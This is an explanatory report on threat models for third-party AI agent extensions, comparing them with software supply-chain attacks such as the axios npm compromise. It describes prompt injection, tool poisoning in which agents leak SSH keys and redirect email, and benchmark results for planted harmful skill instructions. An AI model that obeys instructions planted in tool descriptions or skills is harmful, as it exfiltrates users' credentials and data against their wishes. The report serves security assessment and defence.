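# Threat models for third-party agent extensions that run code and instruct the agent

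## What agent extensions are and what a threat model states

An agent extension is a third-party plugin, tool server or skill added to an AI agent. It can run code on the user's machine, as any software package can, and it also supplies text that the agent follows. Security engineers have long experience judging programs from strangers, and they have a threat model for them, which describes who might attack, by what route and under which assumptions. It is much less clear whether that model still holds when the package also tells an agent what to do.

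### Agents, hosts and context

A language model takes in text and produces text. OpenAI pointed out in *ChatGPT plugins*, the announcement of its first extensions, that this is all a model can do by itself, and that another process has to carry out any useful instructions in its output. An agent is a language model connected to tools that carry out these instructions, so its output causes actions such as running a command or sending data.

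The host is the software that runs the agent, loads its extensions and grants or refuses its actions. Examples are Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The host works in a loop. It assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output: the system prompt (the host's standing instructions), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier actions. If the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the host allows or refuses it. If it allows the request, it runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe how the host runs a skill's command on the user's machine with the user's privileges, captures whatever the program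 prints, including error messages, and inserts it into the conversation.

All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. Hosts label the parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt and the user more weight than a web page, but that weighing happens inside the model and no separate mechanism enforces it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills with databases. A web shop that looks up a customer can send the database the query and the customer's name through separate channels. If someone types query code into the name field, the database searches for that text as a name and doesn't run it. A skill has only one channel for its author's instructions and the data it works on. Both are natural language, the model processes them identically, and the host has no basis for refusing to treat a retrieved sentence as an instruction.

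Prompt injection exploits this. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that the agent already treats as instructions. With a chatbot, the attacker usually types them into the conversation. With an extension, the author can write them into a tool description or an instruction file. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. This can happen even when the extension's author is honest and the user has only asked for a summary.

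### Plugins, tool servers and skills

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. A plugin's developer ran a web service and published two files about it. The manifest gave the plugin's name, a contact address and two descriptions of what it did, one for people and one for the model. The API specification listed the service's operations and the type of each parameter. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) uses the plugin of Kayak, a travel search site, as an example. Once a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT added the model's version of the description and the list of operations to the context. When the user asked for a flight, the model selected the plugin based on its description, chose the flight-search operation and filled in parameters such as the place of departure. The search ran on Kayak's server, and no plugin code ran on the user's machine. The model then used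 the result that the server returned to write its answer.

Iqbal and his co-authors counted only 268 plugins in the plugin store in June 2023. According to a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them from 19 March 2024, and existing conversations could continue until 9 April. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute the low uptake to the format, which required authors to know how to write an API specification and could not express a procedure of several steps through typed calls to a remote service.

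In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented a shared protocol, MCP, for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Previously, every application needed its own connector to every tool, so M applications and N tools called for up to M × N connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, or M + N in all. Ten applications and fifty tools therefore need 60 implementations instead of up to 500 connectors. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this protocol, and Anthropic provided ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. In the first version, the servers were processes that Anthropic's desktop application started on the user's own computer, as Willison noted in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). According to the current Model Context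 Protocol documentation, a server can be local or remote. The host opens a separate connection to each server, and the full conversation is supposed to stay with the host, so that a server receives only what it needs.

Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the server supplies a name, a free-text description and a schema for each tool. The schema fixes the parameters and their types as strictly as a plugin's did, but the model relies on the description to decide whether to use the tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol does not require any particular way of asking the person.

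MCP is very widely used. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits with its July 2026 release. That release also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep state between calls can give the model an identifier to pass back as an argument, which puts a little more of the server's bookkeeping into the model's context.

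Anthropic followed with skills in October 2025. A skill has no typed interface. Its author writes instructions in plain language, adding scripts if the task needs them, and the agent reads the instructions when they seem relevant. People can publish a skill without knowing how to program. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified. ClawHub, the largest public registry of skills, held 48,682 of them by 17,130 authors when Li, Guo and colleagues copied it in March 2026. Of these skills, 44.3% contained executable code and the rest contained only text.

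The terms for extensions have become confusing. Anthropic now uses "plugin" for a bundle used to share skills, which is unrelated to the ChatGPT plugins of 2023. The Model Context Protocol draft specification lists "Skills over MCP" as an optional feature, which lets a tool server deliver skills too. One product may well be a server, a skill and a plugin at once, so an assessor will have to look at what it contains rather than rely on the label.

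### What a skill contains and when the agent reads it

A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md, the instruction file, which opens with a short header and continues in plain language. The header gives a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the company's documentation of the format for its own products, asks authors to state in the description what the skill does and when the agent should use it. Below the header, the author can write anything, such as a procedure to follow, a script to run, or a web address to consult. The folder may also hold the scripts themselves and reference files such as templates or further instructions.

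In this invented example, a bookkeeper at a small firm installs a skill called invoice-filing on her laptop. The skill's parts are of kinds found in real skills.

| Part of the invoice-filing skill | What it holds | When it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "Files supplier invoices by supplier and month. Use when the user mentions invoices." | At startup, in every session |
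| Instruction file | A page of steps: run the script on each new PDF, rename the file, move it to the supplier's folder, add a line to the ledger | When the model judges the skill relevant |
| Script | A Python program that finds the supplier, date and amount in a PDF | It runs on demand, and only its printed output enters the context |
| Dependency | A PDF-reading library from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, with no version fixed | Never as text; the library's code runs inside the script |
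| Setup page | A page on the author's website, which the instruction file links to for first-time setup | When the agent opens the link |

The host loads skills in stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. At startup it puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. These take up roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). If the bookkeeper has fifty skills, each of her sessions begins with about 5,000 tokens of third-party text in the prompt, even when she uses none of them.

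She now asks the agent to file the morning's invoices, and the model compares her request with the descriptions. Li, Wu and colleagues write this step as a function r(q, m), where q is the request and m is a skill's name and description. Its value is 1 if the skill applies and 0 if it does not. The model itself determines this value by reading q and m, and the skill's author wrote m. If r is 1, the agent opens SKILL.md with the same command-line tool it uses for any other file, which loads the whole instruction file, normally under 5,000 tokens, into the context.

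The rest stays on disk until it is needed. The agent reads a reference file when the instructions point to it and the task requires it. It runs a script without reading it, and receives only what the script prints. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* presents this as a way to save context, since a script can process a long PDF without either one being loaded into context, which makes the amount of material in a skill "effectively unbounded". It also limits what an assessor can learn from the agent. If the invoice script prints only that it has read three invoices, the agent sees only that line and cannot report what else the script did.

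A skill's folder may include an installer, but Li, Guo and colleagues point out that the host does not run it automatically, whereas the model reads SKILL.md every time it uses the skill. Setup steps in SKILL.md, or on the page it links to, therefore take effect when the agent reads and follows them. The dependency is downloaded when a script starts. *Agent Skills Threat Model*, by the software-security company SafeDep, shows how a Python script can name the libraries it needs in a comment at its top. The tool that starts the script then downloads their newest versions from PyPI before running anything. The skill's author could prevent this by pinning each library to one exact version, ideally with a hash of its content. Pinning is optional, and invoice-filing's author has not done it.

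### The parts of a threat model

Iqbal and colleagues define threat modelling as a process for systematically finding a system's vulnerabilities in order to improve its security. The written result, the threat model, names the assets, which are the things worth protecting. On the bookkeeper's laptop, these include the invoices, the suppliers' bank details, her saved passwords and the ability to send mail in her name. The threat model also describes what the adversary wants, can do and cannot do. It lists the entry points where the adversary's input can get in, such as a published skill or an incoming PDF. It marks the trust boundaries, where data or control passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and should be checked, such as between the registry and the laptop. Finally, it records the assumptions that were accepted without testing. If an assumption turns out to be false,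 the conclusions that depend on it are no longer supported.

Two published threat models for agent skills show how much a threat model depends on the adversary it assumes. Li, Wu and colleagues consider an adversary who writes skills and publishes them under any identity. This person can change a skill after people have installed it, register package names on PyPI, control any web page the skill fetches, take over an honest author's account and inflate download counts. The adversary cannot alter the language model, break cryptography or force anyone to install anything. The paper also lists the assumptions built into the skills framework: that a skill's description matches its behaviour, that the files in the folder are the ones the user approved, and that one approval covers every later use. It excludes attacks on the language model itself and flaws in the operating system.

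Li, Guo and colleagues assume that the skill's author is honest. Their adversary can read the published skill but cannot change it, the registry or the user's request, and controls only outside content that the agent will process, such as a document or an email. The adversary tries to run code or read credentials on the user's machine by exploiting a mistake the author made. Deliberately malicious skills are out of scope. A reviewer who used this model for invoice-filing would examine how the script handles a strange supplier name in a PDF, but not whether the author is malicious. A reviewer who looked only for malicious authors could pass an honest author's careless script. A bookkeeper would therefore need to know which threat model a reviewer used to understand the result. Iqbal and colleagues went further than either group and assumed no trust between users, plugins and the platform,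 so any of them could attack the others or be attacked by them.

A threat model has to specify an adversary and a setting. A list of vulnerabilities, though sometimes presented as a threat model, records only flaws, typically by their entries in the public CVE catalogue. An extension is malicious if its author built it to harm and vulnerable if it contains an unintended flaw. A flaw is reachable if an attacker's input can get to it in actual use. Among ClawHub skills whose dependencies Li, Guo and colleagues could resolve, 49.6% relied on a library version with a known CVE, but the agent's input reached the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of those affected. A list of CVEs would include all the affected skills without distinguishing between them. It would also omit a malicious skill that has no unintended flaw, such as one built to copy the bookkeeper's passwords. A catalogue of threats,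 such as the eleven that SafeDep names for an untrusted skill, is closer to a threat model because it describes ways of attacking, but it still needs an adversary and a setting before anyone can decide which of the eleven matter on a given laptop.

A risk score combines likelihood and severity into one number and leaves out the conditions behind it, which can vary even for an unchanged skill. According to Anthropic's documentation, a skill that runs through the Claude API sits in a container with no network access, while the same skill in Claude Code has the same network access as any other program on the computer. A script that tries to send invoices to a stranger would fail in the container but may well succeed in Claude Code. A score can help a reviewer decide which of two hundred skills to review first, but only if the reviewer has already specified the host, the assets and the adversary,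 because otherwise it is unclear what event the score describes.

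## The threat model for software packages

The PDF-reading library that the bookkeeper's invoice-filing skill downloads is an ordinary software package, which is code published for other people's programs to use. Its maintainers keep the source code in a shared repository, where outsiders can propose changes. A build system turns the source into an installable file, and the maintainers upload that file to a registry. A package manager on the user's machine downloads the file and any other packages it needs. An attacker who can't get into the machine directly can tamper with one of these steps and let the package manager deliver the altered code. Engineers call this a supply-chain attack, and the threat model for packages is mostly about preventing it.

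### The steps from source to installation

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software against tampering. It divides a package's life cycle into nine steps and gives a known case for each. Several of its countermeasures rely on provenance, a record of which source code and which build system produced a file.

| Step | What goes wrong | Known case | Countermeasure in SLSA |
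|---|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | The author builds the software to do harm | SpySheriff, malware that its producer offered as anti-spyware | None directly |
| B. Authoring and reviewing | Someone with access adds an unauthorised change | A SushiSwap contractor redirected cryptocurrency to himself or herself | Review by a second person |
| C. Source code management | An attacker breaks into the server that holds the source | PHP, where the attacker added two malicious changes | A better-protected server |
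| D. Build parameters | The publisher builds from something other than the official source | The Great Suspender, a browser extension | Provenance that names the source |
| E. Build process | An attacker tampers with the build system | SolarWinds, with malicious code added during each build | A hardened build system |
| F. Publication | An attacker uploads a file that the official build did not produce | Codecov, through leaked credentials | A provenance check |
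| G. Distribution | A registry or a copy of it serves an altered file | A researcher ran mirrors of popular registries that could have done so | A provenance check |
| H. Selection | The user asks for the wrong package | An imitation of Browserify with a similar name | None directly |
| I. Usage | The user runs the software insecurely | Default passwords left in place | None |

Every dependency, direct or indirect, has its own nine steps. A SLSA level covers only one package, so a program with a high level can still include a library with a low one.

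SLSA assumes that the producer means well and is designed to ensure that the producer's work arrives unaltered. If the producer is the attacker, even a perfect build process will deliver the malware. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* advises consumers to look for another basis for trust, such as many active users who might notice bad code, or a company with a reputation to lose. It says that this is a judgement call.

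*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack tree based on a review of 183 scientific works, along with blog posts and incident reports. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, which is to place malicious code in an open-source package so that other people download and execute it. Each branch is a way to reach that goal. The tree has 107 attack routes, linked to 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities. A later version, in *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Martinez, 2023), has 117 routes.

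The tree has three main branches. An attacker can create a new malicious package and advertise it, give a malicious package a name that people confuse with a legitimate one, or subvert a legitimate package. Subversion is by far the largest branch because it can happen in the source, during the build or in distribution, and at each stage through either a person or a system. The tree does not cover maintainers who turn against their own users. Of the 17 experts whom Ladisa and colleagues surveyed, 12 agreed that the tree was complete. For every main type of attack except newly created malicious packages, most of the 134 software developers in a parallel survey did not know whether they had any protection.

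### Names, accounts and install scripts

Imitating a package's name takes little effort because the attacker doesn't need access to the real project. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name that differs from a popular one by a likely typo, such as "dajngo" for the Python web framework Django. Ladisa and colleagues also list names that reorder the words of the original and names that suggest a trustworthy company, such as "twilio-npm". Checking provenance doesn't help much against these attacks, since the provenance record for the impostor's package can be accurate.

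Dependency confusion works even if the developer types the right name. Suppose a company keeps an internal package called payroll-tools, version 1.4, on a private registry. An attacker who learns the name publishes a different payroll-tools on the public registry and numbers it 99.0. If the company's package manager checks both registries and takes the highest version, it installs the attacker's code inside the company's network. Alex Birsan, a security researcher, described the method in February 2021. Willison (2021) noted that one setting of pip, the Python package manager, produced this behaviour. Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) reported that Birsan breached 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Tesla, and received $130,000 in rewards for reporting the problem.

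Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* traces dependency confusion to companies referring to internal packages by name. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's TAG Security group takes a similar view in its catalogue of attacks, where *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* classes the cause as faulty configuration. Organisations had to correct this one repository or build at a time.

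In a maintainer account takeover, the attacker obtains the password or access token of someone who can publish a trusted package, then releases a malicious version under the package's real name. Ladisa and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study of malicious packages, rank this as the second most common attack route, after typosquatting. The malicious version can reach all of the package's users, and projects that accept new versions automatically can install it without any mistake by the user.

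Many package managers also let a package run a script during installation. This has legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's processor, but it also lets malicious code run before any program has used the package. Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, recalls a decade of work on questions such as whether these scripts should run by default and whether the setting that disables them works everywhere.

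### The axios compromise of March 2026

An attack on axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests with more than 100 million downloads a week, combined several of these techniques. About two weeks before the attack, someone began a social-engineering campaign against the library's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. The campaign involved impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting. According to Saayman's post-mortem, parts of which Openwall (2026) reproduces, malware on his computer gave the attacker his npm credentials.

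On 30 March the attacker used a separate account to publish plain-crypto-js, an imitation of the well-known crypto-js library. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* shows that the package's author and repository fields pointed to the real crypto-js project, so anyone who followed the link to check the package would have found harmless source code.

Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* reports that the attacker took over Saayman's npm account early on 31 March and changed its email address to lock him out. The attacker then published two new versions of axios, one for each of its release lines. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* compared one of them with its predecessor and found that all 85 of the library's source files were identical and that the only change was one line, naming plain-crypto-js, added to the file that lists dependencies.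 Axios never called this package, but installing axios with npm also installed plain-crypto-js and ran its install script, which downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, reports that the trojan worked across operating systems. npm removed both versions within about three hours.

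According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account*, the attacker bypassed axios's automated release process. In SLSA's terms, the attack happened at publication (step F) and then became a dependency threat for everyone who installed the new version.

### What lock files, provenance and trusted publishing prevent

Developers usually specify which versions of a dependency their project will accept. An npm project can allow any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, and the package manager then installs the newest one in that range. This is called a floating dependency. A lock file records the exact version of every package in the project's dependency tree, including indirect dependencies. It can also record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. Installing from the lock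 file installs the same versions each time, and the package manager rejects a file whose hash does not match.

A lock file that records versions and hashes keeps a project from unknowingly installing a new release, or altered content under an old version number. A project that installed from a lock file made before 31 March would have kept its older version of axios. But a lock file doesn't check whether a version is malicious, so a developer who regenerated it during those three hours could have recorded the malicious release and its hash.

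Provenance is a record of where the file came from. At the first of SLSA's three build levels, the record exists. At the second, the build system generates and signs it, so the project's own build scripts can't forge it. At the third, the system also isolates builds from one another and from the signing keys. Whoever installs the package, or the registry on their behalf, checks the record against expected values, such as the official repository and the usual build steps. A file fails this check if it was built from someone else's copy of the code, altered after the build, or uploaded by hand by an attacker with stolen credentials. A package manager that required provenance from axios's own release process could therefore have refused the two malicious versions. It would have had less reason to refuse plain-crypto-js, since the attacker owned that package and could have built it on a reputable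 build system.

Trusted publishing addresses the theft of publishing credentials. The maintainer tells the registry which automated workflow may publish the package. For each release, the workflow proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential, so nobody needs to keep a permanent publishing token on a laptop. The axios project had enabled this feature, but according to the security firm Halborn, its release workflow also used a long-lived npm token, and the attacker obtained one. Saayman's post-mortem refers more generally to account credentials. Either way, trusted publishing offers little protection while an older publishing method still works.

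Pinning is a simpler measure, and the experts surveyed by Ladisa and colleagues rated it among the three safeguards with the best ratio of usefulness to cost. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested how much it achieves on npm. The study reconstructed the dependency trees of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects from GitHub at five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, once with each project's own version ranges and once with all its direct dependencies pinned. It then counted the links in each tree that would accept a new release automatically, because a malicious update could enter through any of them.

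The average fell from 432 floating links to 428. A project can pin only the dependencies it names itself, and the median GitHub project in the sample named 11 while inheriting another 150. The effect also depends on the size of the tree. In the regression that He and colleagues fitted, pinning changes the natural logarithm of the number of floating links (plus one) by

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n),

where n is the number of packages in the tree. With 20 packages this comes to about −0.27, or roughly 23% fewer floating links. The two terms cancel at 498 packages by the authors' calculation, and beyond that point pinning makes matters worse. A tree of 2,000 packages would have some 13% more floating links. About a quarter of the GitHub projects were above the threshold.

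The increase comes from how npm resolves conflicts. If two parts of a program need the same library and their version ranges overlap, npm can install one copy for both. If one part requires an exact version that the other can't use, npm installs two copies, and each may bring floating dependencies of its own. Other package managers generally allow only one version of a library, so He and colleagues expect pinning to be of little use there, but not harmful. In npm, pinning also raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70, assuming developers never updated anything by hand.

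These results concern only the pinning of direct dependencies, so they don't quite contradict the experts. He and his colleagues recommend that application developers lock the whole tree and share the lock file with everyone who works on the project, as 44% of the GitHub projects did. Library authors can't lock the tree for their users, because npm ignores a library's lock file when someone installs the library as a dependency. In the researchers' simulation, the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update. This cut the average reach of an attack by 30%, or by 76% if npm also let packages pass their locked trees on to their users. Both figures optimistically assume that the maintainers recognise every malicious update.

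### Five assumptions about packages

The threat lists and safeguards depend on assumptions about what a package is and how people use it. Neither SLSA nor Ladisa and colleagues list these assumptions, so the five below are a reconstruction for comparison with agent extensions.

1. A component's code settles its behaviour.
2. A component acts with the authority of the program that loads it. Authority here means the set of actions a component is able to cause, whether or not anyone meant it to.
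3. A person chooses the component.
4. What the reviewer approved is what runs, and removing it ends the matter.
5. A developer writes the calls into the component.

Agent extensions give reason to doubt all five assumptions, because an extension's text also steers the agent, the extension may receive more authority than its task needs, the agent may help choose it, it can change after approval, and a model composes the calls. But none of the assumptions is entirely true of packages either.

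SLSA's advice to trust code rather than individuals assumes that code is "static and analyzable". This is largely right for a package, since the computer executes the code and not the manual. However, the code may fetch more code. In the axios attack, the install script downloaded the trojan from elsewhere, so it was not in any package that a reviewer could have read. Ladisa and colleagues also describe malicious code that runs only on a certain operating system or at a certain stage, such as testing, so a reviewer who runs the package may see nothing unusual. Code can also be disguised as documentation. *Threats & mitigations* describes a hypothetical project that requires a second reviewer for every change except changes to documentation, identified by the file ending .md. An attacker can then submit a malicious program named help.md without anyone having to review it.

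Once a program loads a library, the library can normally do whatever the program can. A library for formatting dates can read the customer database if the program can. The program's permissions therefore limit what the library can do while the program runs. Install scripts are an exception, because they run with the permissions of whoever installs the package, often a developer or an automated build system. After the axios attack, United Nations University advised affected users to replace cloud access keys, database credentials and the keys they use to log in to other machines. The program that needed axios may have had no access to any of these. Sandboxing, which confines code to a restricted environment, can give a package less authority than the program would otherwise have.

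Developers choose the 11 dependencies that the median GitHub project names, but hardly any of its 150 indirect dependencies. Those who installed axios on 31 March had chosen axios, but not its dependency plain-crypto-js. In dependency confusion, a person chooses the name, but the package manager selects which of two packages with that name to install. Ladisa and colleagues consider it impractical for any one consumer to review so many dependencies rigorously. In practice, people trust the community to notice problems in the packages they didn't choose.

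With floating versions, the code that gets installed may differ from the code that was reviewed. A complete lock file with hashes largely prevents this. If a package is vulnerable but not malicious, installing a corrected version may well be enough, provided that nobody has exploited the flaw. Removing a malicious package may not be enough, because it may already have copied passwords or installed something else. United Nations University warned that anyone who inspected plain-crypto-js after the infection would find a clean description file with no install script, and that npm's audit command would not reveal the compromise. It advised people who had installed axios during the exposure window to assume the worst, whatever the inspection showed.

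Li and colleagues state outright the last assumption, that a developer writes and reviews the calls into a traditional package. Because these calls are in the program's source code, an analyst can trace which functions they use and what data they pass, and can often work out whether a vulnerability in a library is reachable. But an install script can run without any call, as happened with axios. A developer may also write a sensible call without controlling the data that passes through it. In Log4Shell, the 2021 vulnerability in the Java logging library Log4j, developers had called the library to record a line of text, and attackers could supply that text.

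## How an extension's text steers the agent

The package model's first assumption is that a component's code determines its behaviour. This is largely true for packages but not for agent extensions. Two versions of invoice-filing with identical scripts can lead the agent to do quite different things if their instruction files differ.

### Influence, code execution and documentation

An extension has influence over an agent's behaviour if its text, by being in the context, changes which actions the agent takes. An assessor could measure this by giving the agent the same request many times with the text and many times without it. The influence of a text e on an action a is then

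P(a | c, e) − P(a | c),

where c is the rest of the context and P is the probability that the agent takes the action. If the agent emails the ledger to an outside address in 40 of 100 runs with the text and in none without it, the text's influence on that action is 0.4.

Code execution is more predictable than a model's response to text. When the laptop runs the invoice script with the same inputs and surroundings, it carries out the same operations each time. Text only changes how likely the model is to do something, because the model may follow a sentence, ignore it or refuse. Text often leads to code execution, as when a sentence in SKILL.md prompts the agent to run a command, but it can also do harm without any code. An instruction to round every amount up would falsify the bookkeeper's ledger even if the skill contained no script. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026)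 describes a code channel for harmful scripts in malicious skills and an instruction channel for harmful directions in their text.

Some developers will switch off a security check if a library's manual advises it, but they first have to read and judge the advice. An agent that reads the same page can act on it within seconds, using tools it already has. The same README file can therefore be harmless documentation for one user and influence what another user's agent does.

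### Tool descriptions that work without a call

The host loads every skill's description at startup, and MCP tool descriptions in much the same way, so a description can affect the agent even if the user never uses the extension. If the description of invoice-filing contained a rule about emails, the rule would be in the context when the bookkeeper asked for help with a letter, even if she never filed an invoice.

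Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in a tool description. The company's researchers connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a server whose only tool added two numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent followed instructions in the tool's description. It read a file of credentials for other servers and a private SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and passed both to the server in an extra parameter. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the key was not visible.

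The researchers then added a trusted server with a tool for sending email, and planted a rule about that tool in the description of the adding tool. The agent sent the user's emails to the attacker, although the user had named another recipient. It did not have to call the adding tool to do this. Willison comments that language models trust anything that can send them convincing text, which exposes them to confused deputy attacks, where someone gets a program to use authority that they lack themselves.

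These demonstrations used a single host. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often the method works in *MCPTox*. They wrote 1,348 test cases using 353 genuine tools from 45 public MCP servers, and each case paired a harmless request with one poisoned tool. They put the poisoned tool's description in the system prompt beside the server's genuine tools and recorded which tools the model tried to call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool for the harmful action, so the poisoned tool never ran.

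Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The rate was lowest for Qwen3-14b with reasoning switched off (5.1%) and highest for OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%). More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better instruction following. Switching on reasoning raised the rate for Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%. The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, left the user's intended tool call in place and changed one parameter, such as the recipient of an email.

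Attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants instructions in tool output, almost never worked when researchers moved them into tool descriptions. The texts gave an order without saying when it applied, and a description is in the agent's context long before the relevant request arrives. Reviewers should therefore look closely at any sentence in a description that sets a rule for other tools or later requests.

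*MCPTox* tested models from 2025 or earlier. It also measured only the calls that the models attempted, and a host that showed each call in full to an attentive user could have blocked some of them.

### The missing boundary between instructions and data

A language model never reaches a point where it has finished reading instructions and can treat the rest of its input as data. A database does when it runs a parameterised query. It first parses the query, with a placeholder for a value such as a customer's name, and fixes which operations it will perform. Nothing in the name can then add another operation.

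However, parameterised queries protect a database only against harmful values. If a stranger writes the query itself, the database will run it. A skill's author likewise writes the agent's instructions, so an agent that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still follow a malicious skill.

In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) say that many defences against prompt injection don't apply to skills. Some of these defences mark outside text with special delimiters, and others train the model to ignore instructions in sections reserved for data. Both try to find instructions where there should be none, but a skill file consists entirely of instructions, so the difficulty is telling which of them are bad. Stricter designs work out the agent's permitted actions in advance from trusted input, such as the user's request. Skills don't fit these designs well,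 because people install them to supply steps that the request leaves out.

Li, Wu and colleagues rate the boundary between instructions and data as secure in ChatGPT plugins, partial in MCP and missing in skills. They base the MCP rating on its typed parameters, but tool poisoning uses the free-text description, which the types don't restrict. Their rating for plugins seems generous because ChatGPT also put a free-text description of each plugin into the context.

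### What Skill-Inject measured

Schmotz and colleagues took 23 skills, for work such as editing documents and handling payments, and planted harmful instructions in them. Thirty were "obvious" instructions that no agent should ever carry out, such as deleting the whole file system or encrypting the user's files as ransomware does. Another 41 were "contextual", such as backing up every edited file to an outside server, which might be normal practice at one firm and a data leak at another. The researchers paired the instructions with ordinary tasks to make 202 tests, which they ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

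For the contextual instructions, the system prompt either allowed the action, warned against it or did not mention it. When the prompt did not mention the action, agents carried out the planted instruction in 41.0% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 79.0% with Gemini 3 Flash, with the other models in between. Not all of these cases are clear failures, because an agent often can't know whether a firm has approved a backup server. The warning removed this ambiguity and reduced the average rate across three models from 46.8% to 26.1%.

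When the attacker also planted one sentence in the skill's description, the rate under the warning rose to 43.7%, close to its level without a warning. Across all conditions, the added sentence raised the rate by an average of 10.6 or 14.1 percentage points; the study's text and table give different figures. Because the main file also contained a planted instruction, the result doesn't show how much a description can achieve alone.

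The models differed widely on the obvious instructions. The researchers also placed the same instruction at five positions in the skill file and counted how often it worked in at least one.

| Model | Success in a single run | Success at one or more of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
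| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the researchers used different subsets of instructions and different language models to judge the results.

Attacks of this kind also work on newer models. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and host with 879 attacks on 71 skills. A program checked whether each attack had caused the intended harm, such as sending private data to the attacker's address. Poisoned skills that could cause harm within one session succeeded in up to 86.3% of cases. This figure doesn't estimate how often skills cause harm in normal use, because the researchers planted attacks only in files that agents opened or ran in at least 30% of ordinary runs, and discarded attacks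 found unworkable in trial runs.

### Harm divided between text and code

An attacker can also split a harmful action between the text and the code so that neither looks wrong alone. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions require the agent to run a backup script on the finished file. The script uploads whatever file it receives to a fixed address, so the user's presentations go to a stranger. Someone who reads only the instructions sees a routine backup, while someone who reads only the script sees an uploader, which many legitimate skills need, and can't tell what the agent will pass to it. The paper presents the skill as a real-world example but cites it from the *Skill-Inject* research group's repository, so it's probably a demonstration.

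The same division would work in invoice-filing. If its text included an instruction to archive each invoice and its script uploaded the file to the author's server, the suppliers' bank details would leave the laptop. To catch this, a reviewer has to trace the invoice from the sentence that selects it to the code that sends it. A scanner that examines each file separately can miss the connection. Rejecting every skill with an uploader would stop this attack but would also block legitimate skills that synchronise files or send reports.

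Putting the harmful part of an attack in a script can also make the attack more effective. In *Skill-Inject*, contextual attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time with a script and 53.8% with plain text. For obvious attacks, the figures were 62.8% and 53.7%. Schmotz and colleagues report that the models often ran a script without checking it. They suggest that developers have trained models to recognise harmful code in their input, which doesn't help if the model never reads the file.

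*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) found that attacks through code were the most effective overall, but that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were most vulnerable to attacks through instructions. A reviewer who checks only the scripts would therefore miss the more effective kind of attack against those two models.

### Should reviewers treat text as code?

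Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating third-party skills as untrusted code by default. There is an argument for reviewing an extension's text as strictly as its code.

1. The text can cause any action that the agent is able to take.
2. The agent often acts without any further check.
3. Therefore the text has the reach of code, and reviewers should hold it to the same standard.

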